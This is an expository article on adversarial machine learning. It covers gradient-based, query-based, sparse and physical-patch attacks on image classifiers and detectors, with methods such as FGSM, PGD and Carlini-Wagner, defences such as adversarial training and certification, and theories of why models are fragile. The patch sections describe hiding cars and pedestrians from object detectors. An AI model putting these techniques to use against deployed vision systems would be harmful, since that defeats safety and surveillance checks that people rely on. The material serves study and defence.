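# Adversarial perturbations and poisoned training data: attacks on classifiers, ranking models and reinforcement-learning policies, and the defences

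## What is attacked, and what the attacker may change

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules that a programmer wrote, which gives an attacker two openings that ordinary software does not have. The attacker can alter the inputs to a trained model or corrupt the examples from which it learns. For example, a spammer can alter an input by padding a message with innocent words to get it past a filter. If the filter retrains on incoming mail, the spammer can also send messages solely to corrupt its training.

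The field began with spam and malicious software, and image recognition later became the usual test bed. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) say this is partly because pixel values vary continuously, so methods from calculus apply to them directly.

### Classifiers, ranking models and policies

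A classifier takes an input, such as an image written as a list of numbers, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. In a neural network, the last step, the softmax, turns raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write $F(x)_i$ for the probability of class $i$, so the predicted label is $C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i$. An attacker therefore only needs to change which class has the highest probability, and that probability need not be close to 1.

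A ranking model scores each candidate, such as a web page, for a given query and sorts the candidates by score. Only the order matters, so someone who wants a page in first place has to raise its score above its rivals', and may be able to do so by editing only that page. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) already mentioned webmasters who manipulated pages and links to rank higher, and search engines that changed their ranking functions to push those pages back down.

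A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which a reinforcement-learning agent picks an action from what it observes. The agent learns by acting in an environment and favouring whatever earns more reward, rather than from a list of correct answers. Each action affects what the agent observes next, so one bad choice can make many later ones worse. The attacker may also be another player in the same environment who never alters the agent's inputs directly.

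### Loss and gradient

Classifiers, ranking models and policies all learn in much the same way, by lowering a loss, a single number that grows as the outputs get worse. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. A ranking loss increases when relevant documents score below irrelevant ones. For a policy, the loss is the negative of the expected reward, so lowering the loss raises the expected reward.

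Write $\theta$ for the model's weights and $L$ for the loss. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Gradient descent takes a small step against it,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and repeats this over many batches of examples until the loss stops falling.

Nothing restricts the calculation to weights. Freeze $\theta$, differentiate with respect to the input $x$ instead, and $\nabla_x L$ shows for each pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. An attacker moves uphill. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by two of its early researchers, recall that this was what let them attack nonlinear classifiers, whose inner workings had looked too tangled to invert. Defenders use the same quantity. Adversarial training,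 a widely used defence, searches for harmful inputs while the model is still learning and lowers the loss on those:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $y$ the correct label, $\delta$ the attacker's change to the input and $\epsilon$ the limit on its size. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. Attackers can also use gradients to alter training data, but this takes more computation because they have to work out how a changed example will affect the trained weights.

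### Altered inputs, poisoned data and plain bad data

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a trained model give a wrong output. An input with such a change is called an adversarial example. Data poisoning means inserting, deleting or altering training examples to change what the model learns. A defence against one kind of attack may not protect against the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that adversarial training can make a classifier more robust to small changes in individual inputs and still miss a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker planted in training. Removing outliers from the training set does not guarantee that the classifier will correctly handle slightly altered copies of a particular image.

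Data can also be bad without an attacker, as when tired annotators mislabel images, sensors drift, or fog or motion blur spoils photographs. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for image classifiers, has a separate ranking for natural corruptions and scores it by the average over types and severities, since nobody is picking the worst case. Malicious data differs because it depends on the model. Dalvi and colleagues made this point about learning methods that follow drifting data, which allow for changes over time but not for changes made in response to the classifier.

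*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared random noise with perturbations computed against a specific network, using handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. The computed perturbations, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Random testing can miss such failures altogether. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, a flaw that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing. Someone who gathers data from many sources often cannot tell beforehand which are hostile and which are careless.

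### Goal, knowledge and budget

A model's robustness can be judged only against a specified attacker. A threat model specifies what that attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence itself, arguing that without one there may be no experiment that could refute the claim that the defence works.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the label the attacker chose. In malware detection, the attacker may only need malicious files to be classified as harmless. Biggio and Roli also distinguish integrity attacks, which get certain inputs past the system without disrupting its normal operation, from availability attacks, which disrupt the system for legitimate users.

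A white-box attacker has full access to the model's weights, while a black-box attacker can only query the model or work from a substitute they trained. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds "no-box" attackers, who have no direct access to the model, and counts computing effort as a further limit. Biggio and Roli doubt that an attacker ever knows nothing, since anyone attacking a classifier of animals knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals. Most evaluations assume white-box access, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. A defence that withstands every white-box attacker within some budget also withstands every black-box attacker within that budget, but a defence that withstands black-box attackers may still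 fail against white-box ones.

For inputs, the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the label "dog" would then be correct. Some settings need a different kind of limit. A malware author may rewrite any amount of a file as long as it still does its harm. Dalvi and colleagues assign a cost to each change, so a spammer, whose advertisement sells nothing if edited beyond recognition, stops editing once the cost exceeds the gain from getting through. In poisoning, the natural budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker controls.

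### Norms, and what 8/255 means for a pixel

A norm turns a whole perturbation into one number. The general formula is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big( \sum_i |\delta_i|^p \Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$, the Lp norm adds up the absolute changes (L1), and with $p = 2$ it gives straight-line distance (L2). As $p$ grows without limit, only the largest change counts (L-infinity). L0, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of entries that change. For the perturbation $(0.03, -0.04, 0)$, L0 is 2, L1 is 0.07, L2 is 0.05 and L-infinity is 0.04. Biggio and Roli note that on images, L2 and L-infinity limits normally produce a faint change spread over all the pixels, whereas an L1 limit produces strong changes to a few pixels, like salt-and-pepper noise.

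Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11, because the scale stops at 0. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colours each, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values.

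If every value moves by the full 8 steps, the L2 size of the change is $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255$, or about 1.74. The usual L2 budget for the same images is 0.5, which allows a change of only 2.3 steps in every value, or 127 steps in a single value. Robustness in one norm is thus weak evidence of robustness in another. Croce and colleagues adopted 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for the larger ImageNet photographs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still uses 8/255 on CIFAR, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still uses 4/255 on ImageNet.

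Norms only roughly measure what people notice. Shifting a detailed image sideways by one pixel can produce a large L2 change that no viewer would spot. Conversely, a change within a norm limit can be easy to detect automatically. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that, at a limit of 8/255, the RobustBench leaderboard's standard set of attacks, AutoAttack, alters images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors, however, so the finding doesn't cover an attacker who knows that one is in place.

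Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets describe real attackers poorly, but defend them as a minimum test, arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. This claim seems too strong when the attacker can only stick tape on a road sign and can't control individual pixels. Still, a norm budget is precise, and anyone can check whether an attack stayed within it.

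### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Researchers measure robust accuracy as the share it still classifies correctly under the attacks they tried. They would like to know the share that no allowed perturbation can break, but they can't check every perturbation. At 8/255, each colour value has up to 17 possible settings, so one CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ permitted variants, a number with 3,780 digits. Exact methods that avoid checking every variant are also limited. Croce and colleagues cite proofs that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves it efficiently in general.

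Researchers therefore run attacks, but an attack that finds nothing may have been too weak, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure. If a classifier gets 920 of 1,000 test images right and one attack breaks 300 of these, its robust accuracy is 62%. If a second attack breaks another 40, the figure drops to 58%. Further attacks can only lower it or leave it unchanged. On the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues printed, the top CIFAR-10 model of the time had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack, which an additional attack lowered to 66.56%. The small drop is reassuring about those two attacks, but a different one could still find more errors.

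Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. It is the share of test inputs for which the model is right and a proof shows that no allowed change can make it wrong. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) defines it for a given radius, counting an input only if the prediction is correct at every point within that distance. If a proof covers 400 of the 1,000 images in the example, the true figure lies between 40% and 58%. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) stresses that a certificate holds against any attacker within the norm budget, while measured robust accuracy covers only a fixed list of attacks. However, certificates often greatly understate a model's robustness, especially if the model was not trained for certification. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) applies the measure to poisoning,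 counting an input as certified if no poisoning of the training examples within a fixed budget could change the answer.

### From spam filters to deep networks

The first attacks on learned classifiers targeted spam filters. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks from 2004 on a filter called POPFile. In one, adding random words got only 0.04% of the altered messages delivered. In the other, the attacker used hidden images to learn which messages had arrived, and 10,000 attempts on one user revealed a small set of words that worked. Also in 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer, assuming that each side knew the other's position. In 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped that assumption and showed how to learn enough about a linear filter to defeat it. Vassilev and colleagues date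 the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008 against spam filters. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to attack, and in 2013 one team reported that its most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files had succeeded for only 0.025% of the samples. Biggio and Roli explain that this attack was suited to linear classifiers, and their own group soon evaded nonlinear ones, including small neural networks, by following the gradient. In December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported the same weakness in deep networks for image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples". They were studying what such networks learn, not security, and had looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. By Biggio and Roli's account, they expected the objects or the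 background to change visibly, but the changes were almost imperceptible.

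## How an adversarial perturbation is computed

For a large network, a white-box attacker can only approximate the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most within the budget. The approximation that needs the least computation treats the loss as linear near the image.

### One step along the gradient

Write $g = \nabla_x L$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small change,

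$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

Under an L-infinity budget, each $\delta_i$ can take any value from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore maximize each term of the sum separately, choosing $+\epsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative:

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient. It changes each pixel in the direction that increases the loss. Pixels with a tiny effect move as far as those with a large one, because the norm limits only the largest change to any pixel. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and changes the pixels to reduce it.

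A linear classifier shows why such small changes add up. Suppose it takes a CIFAR-10 image, multiplies each of the 3,072 colour values by a weight, sums the results with a constant, and answers "cat" if the score is positive. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let a photograph of a cat score +0.5. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each shift moves the score by about 0.0003, but all of them push it the same way:

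$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

The score drops to −0.46 and the answer flips. Even 5/255 would have been enough.

If the attacker picks each sign at random, most of the shifts cancel. The sum of $n$ random signs typically has size $\sqrt{n}$, so the score moves by about $\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times 8/255 \approx 0.017$, up or down. Flipping the answer would take a move nearly 29 times as large. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, with $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the worst perturbation moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. Its effect therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of random signs typically grows only with the square root.

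For a two-class linear model, the fast gradient sign method finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. For deep networks the method is only an approximation, but it still made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A budget of 0.25 is about eight times 8/255, though people can still read the digits. They also changed how GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, classified a photograph by shifting pixel values by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

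### Many small steps

The straight-line approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. Many networks are built from linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its fast-gradient-sign version crosses more of these pieces than a path in a random direction. The gradient at the starting point may therefore be a poor guide by the end of the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes it along the way:

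1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Project: wherever a value has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original, set it back to the limit, and keep all values in the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

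As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y))\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$, a red value that started at 120 and has reached 127 would next move to 129, so the projection sets it back to 128. For an L2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation to the permitted length.

The extra steps matter most against networks that already resist the one-step attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports attacks on a CIFAR-10 network made more robust through adversarial training. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the one-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty.

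They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the final losses for each image were very similar. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss. Their own results on handwritten digits are a reason for some caution, because accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.3% when they increased the attack from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts.

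### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes the budget and looks for a change within it that succeeds. Carlini and Wagner instead look for the smallest change that makes the network output a chosen label $t$. Their L2 attack minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot m(x+\delta), \qquad m(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the raw score of class $i$ before the softmax. With $\kappa = 0$, the term $m$ is positive while some other class is ahead of $t$ and reaches zero when $t$ catches up. From then on, only the size of the change counts. A larger $\kappa$ pushes the image further into the target class, so that the network misclassifies it with more confidence.

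The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If $c$ is too small, the optimizer hardly changes the original image, and if it is too large, the optimizer makes a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran 20 rounds of binary search for $c$, with 10,000 gradient steps in each round. To keep pixel values valid without clipping them, they wrote each value as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i)+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimized over $w_i$.

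They used raw scores because the gradient of the cross-entropy varies too much for a single value of $c$ to work throughout the search. It averaged about $2^{-20}$ near the original images and $2^{-1}$ near the closest adversarial examples. Of the seven formulas they compared for $m$, the best produced changes about a third the size of those from the worst.

For the linear classifier above, the smallest successful L2 change is the score divided by the L2 size of the weights, $0.5/0.554 \approx 0.90$. On CIFAR-10 networks, the attack always reached a randomly chosen wrong label, with an average L2 change of 0.33. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that size alters every colour value by about 1.5 steps out of 255. The L-infinity version also always succeeded, with an average largest change of 0.013. The fast gradient sign method succeeded 51% of the time and needed 0.029 when it did.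 Repeating small gradient-sign steps succeeded every time, with an average of 0.014, so most of the L-infinity attack's gain over the fast gradient sign method came from taking many steps.

### Attacks without the weights

An attacker who cannot see the weights can train a substitute model, compute a perturbation against it, and submit the altered image to the target. This works surprisingly often because networks trained separately for the same task tend to share errors. However, *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that such transfer attacks are not guaranteed to succeed.

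The choice of substitute strongly affects how well the attack works. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network directly with seven-step PGD, its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 50.0%. Perturbations computed on a separately trained copy lowered it to 64.2%, and those computed on a network with the same design but trained only on clean images lowered it only to 86.0%.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested every ordered pair among 60 detectors of faked images, 3,540 pairs for each attack. Perturbations transferred better between detectors that shared an underlying network or training data, and which of these mattered more depended on the attack. A low attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended output) can therefore just mean that the tester chose a poor substitute. An average over many substitutes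 can also mislead, because an attacker needs only one that works.

Published success rates for transfer attacks are also hard to compare. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of hundreds of papers, found no standard way of evaluating the attacks and several common sources of unfair comparison. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out that the usual protocol for these attacks allows perturbations of up to 16/255 and counts any wrong label as a success. This limit is four times the usual ImageNet budget, so part of the reported success may come simply from distorting the image.

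If the target answers queries, the attacker can do without a substitute. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) distinguishes score-based attacks, in which each query returns the class scores or probabilities, from decision-based attacks, in which it returns only the predicted label. With scores, the attacker can nudge an input and see how the output changes. For the linear classifier, 3,073 queries reveal every weight: one for the original image and one for each colour value. That becomes expensive for large photographs, so many attacks nudge all the values at once in random directions $u_j$ and average the results to estimate the gradient:

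$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{L(x+\sigma u_j) - L(x)}{\sigma}\, u_j.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the nudge and $q$ is the number of directions. The attacker then uses $\hat g$ in place of the true gradient.

In random search, the attacker proposes a change, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the loss moves the right way, so there is no need to estimate a gradient. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) describes two well-known versions. SimBA tries one direction at a time from a fixed set, while Square Attack alters randomly placed squares that shrink during the search. Both stop when the label changes or the allowed queries run out.

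According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the best score-based attacks can succeed with a few dozen queries, while decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label, need thousands. Hiding the scores slows an attack but doesn't prevent it. With only labels, the attacker usually learns nothing from a small change to the image unless it crosses the boundary between two classes. Many decision-based attacks therefore start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original, keeping the label wrong at each step.

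### A few pixels, or a small total change

A sparse attack changes at most $k$ pixels, each to any colour. In the linear example, a pixel's three colour values can together move the score by at most 0.03, so the attacker needs at least 17 pixels. Deep networks can be far more fragile. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), changing 5 of each image's 1,024 pixels reduced the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network to 6.0%, and changing 10 reduced it to 0.1%.

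Finding those pixels is difficult because the gradient describes small changes, and turning a black pixel white is a large one. On nine CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of altering a new pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* therefore uses the gradient only to suggest changes. At each step it swaps some of the altered pixels for others that look promising, sets the new ones to the extreme colour indicated by the gradient's sign, and runs the network on the result. It keeps the swap only if the loss improves. When the attack accepted every swap instead, it failed on between 11.5 and 29.2 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 images.

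The nine networks had all been trained to withstand L-infinity or L2 perturbations, yet changing 20 pixels reduced their accuracy to between 3.1% and 11.8%. A network trained against sparse attacks kept 58.0% accuracy. The best previous gradient-based attack had reduced that network's accuracy only to 80.5%, and random search without gradients had reduced it to 61.4%. Testing the network with that gradient-based attack alone would have overestimated its robustness by at least 22 percentage points.

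An L1 budget limits only the total change, which usually leads attackers to make a few strong changes. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) show that such strong changes are often unnecessary. They kept the L1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single colour value. In 18 combinations of attack, dataset and normally trained network, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the original attack's success, while the median largest change fell by about 80%.

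The linear classifier helps explain how this is possible. Its weights are all the same size, so flipping the answer takes a total change of 50, however the attacker distributes it. The attacker could change 50 values completely or all 3,072 by 0.016 each. Real networks have unequal gradients, but the experiment suggests that many other values have enough influence for an attacker to change them instead of the few strongest.

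The attacker has to enforce the cap throughout the search. Shirian and colleagues tested one attack on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, and it succeeded on 92.2% of images when they enforced the cap at every step, but on only 46.7% when they clipped the finished perturbation. For another attack, the success rates were 91.9% and 3.8%.

Their 97% is relative to imperfect attacks. On one ImageNet network, an attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search had missed some successful ones. Results also varied much more for adversarially trained networks, and on two of them one attack needed full freedom to concentrate its changes.

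### Patches and physical objects

Someone who prints a pattern and puts it in front of a camera cannot set pixel values directly. The same pattern produces different pixels when the angle, distance or lighting changes, and a perturbation tuned to one exact image may stop working. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) deals with this by optimizing over a whole range $T$ of transformations, a method called expectation over transformation:

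$$\max_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L\big(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\big].$$

At each step, the attacker samples some rotations, scalings and lighting changes, computes the gradient through each of them, and updates the perturbation using the average gradient. For a solid object, the transformations also include rendering it from different viewpoints. The best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles.

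An adversarial patch does not have to be faint. It covers a limited area, within which the attacker may use any printable pattern. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed patches to hide cars from YOLOv3, an older but widely used object detector, with full access to its weights. For each possible object, YOLOv3 gives an objectness score, which estimates the likelihood that an object is there. Woo and Lee optimized each patch to minimize the highest score, with penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

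Woo and Lee compared a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof with 3.2-metre strips laid on the ground around the car. When they added the patterns to images digitally, the strips reduced objectness by 85.5% and the roof patch by 72.6%. Outdoors, the roof patch did better. In footage of a side street from about 40 metres up, it cut average objectness to between 20% and 34% of the normal level, in sun and shade and with cars parked or moving. The strips cut it to 43% in one test and only 75% in another. Woo and Lee suggest that the roof patch stayed effective because it moves with the car, while the strips depend on exact placement. The roof patch was less reliable when filmed from a drone 60 metres above a car park, where it cut objectness to between 21% and 75% of the normal level.

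Part of this effect may come simply from covering the roof. In the digital test, a random pattern there reduced the detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 56.2% to 20.0%, and the optimized pattern reduced it to 6.0%. Woo and Lee give no outdoor figures for a random pattern, so the street results don't separate the effect of covering the roof from the effect of optimizing the pattern. The experiment also used only one detector and three cars. The table of outdoor results cites a 2022 paper by Du, Chen and colleagues, so the measurements may be older than the publication date suggests.

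Patches can also work against detectors they were not optimized against. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, optimized patches against each of eight detectors and tested them digitally on all eight. Average precision fell below 45% for every pair, where 100% is the detector's output without a patch. They also had people wear a printed patch 24 centimetres wide and report high success rates at angles of up to 30 degrees. However, the camera was never more than 1.5 metres away, which is much closer than a typical surveillance camera or an approaching car.

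A complete product may also behave differently from the model inside it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), the first large test of physical attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition, found that some published attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but that overall success was much lower than academic tests had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign's location after a single correct detection, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to prevent detection throughout the car's approach.

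## Why imperceptible changes alter a network's output

Researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. They first suspected the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, together with overfitting, in which a network learns patterns in its training set that don't hold for new data. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers build them largely from linear pieces, which are easier to train, so thousands of tiny changes add up much as they do in the linear classifier above.

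### Local linearity

If the linear explanation is right, the direction of a perturbation should matter more than its exact end point, and wrong answers should fill long stretches instead of scattered pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues found such stretches when they moved digits along the gradient-sign direction. Linearity could also explain why perturbations transfer, because networks trained for the same task would end up with similar weights. To test this, they ran a simple linear classifier on perturbed digits that fooled a deep network. When both models were wrong, the linear classifier gave the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a network that is far from linear because its units respond only near stored points.

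The strict version of the linearity explanation requires an image and its adversarial copy to lie on the same linear piece of the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* tested this and found them on different pieces. A looser version could still hold, because a network can respond almost linearly along a path that crosses many pieces with similar slopes. But Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Linearity also doesn't explain why a network gives any weight to patterns that people can't see.

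### Useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues answer that those patterns help to predict the label. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

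$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A faint texture common in photographs of cats might help a network identify cats but become misleading after a small change to the image. Ordinary training rewards accuracy without testing for such changes, so the network relies on the texture, and an attacker can alter it to count as evidence against a cat. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many such features respond to small parts of recognizable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

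The main evidence is an experiment with deliberately wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image, within an L2 budget of 0.5, until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on this set classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training.

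With random target classes, a perturbation might still introduce a little visible evidence for the new label. A second version of the experiment therefore changed every label to the next class on the list, so that all the cats were labelled "deer". A network that learned from visible shapes would call real cats deer, but the new network still got 43.7% of the test images right.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, doubted that the perturbations were needed. He briefly trained a network, kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A second network trained on these unperturbed images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the first network, so the second partly copies it.

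But copying can't be the full explanation. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) computed perturbations that pushed one network towards a wrong class while pushing ten similar networks towards the right one. They fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations, the new network classified only 2.5% of the test images correctly, even though the labels matched the first network's answers about as well as those in the original experiment.

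Some adversarial examples are therefore "bugs", quirks of one network that don't involve useful features. Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile pattern in the data: telling nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A robust classifier for this task exists, but a network trained until it fitted almost every wrong label changed its answer on nearly all test images after a perturbation of only 0.01. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such bugs exist but argue that fixing them won't be enough while networks also rely on useful but fragile features.

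How often an attack exploits each weakness depends partly on the perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether perturbations against one network also changed the outputs of four others trained in the same way. Many of the perturbations that succeeded at small budgets barely affected the other networks, while most of those that succeeded at larger budgets did affect them. The non-transferring examples were also more fragile than ordinary PGD examples. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes returned 85.7% of the non-transferring examples to their original label, but left 95.1% of the ordinary ones in the attacker's chosen class.

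If fragile features cause the problem, removing them from the data should help even without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on those images gave 21.9% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with zero for ordinary training on the original images and 70.9% for adversarial training. Changing the data therefore improved robustness, but much less than adversarial training did. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the test at 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained fragile features.

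### Why robust learning needs more examples

A network might also fail because it has seen too few images to learn a robust rule. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues prove this for a simple case in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Two classes form Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The entries of $\theta$ are typically of size 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$.

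Suppose the learner estimates $\theta$ by averaging $n$ examples, after flipping the sign of those from the second class, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight then has an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. On clean data these errors mostly cancel, and one example can be enough for 99% accuracy. An attacker can make them all count in the same direction, which moves the score by about $\epsilon d \sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Since the clean score is about $d$, the learner needs

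$$\frac{\epsilon\sigma}{\sqrt n} \lesssim 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \gtrsim \epsilon^2\sigma^2 \propto \epsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

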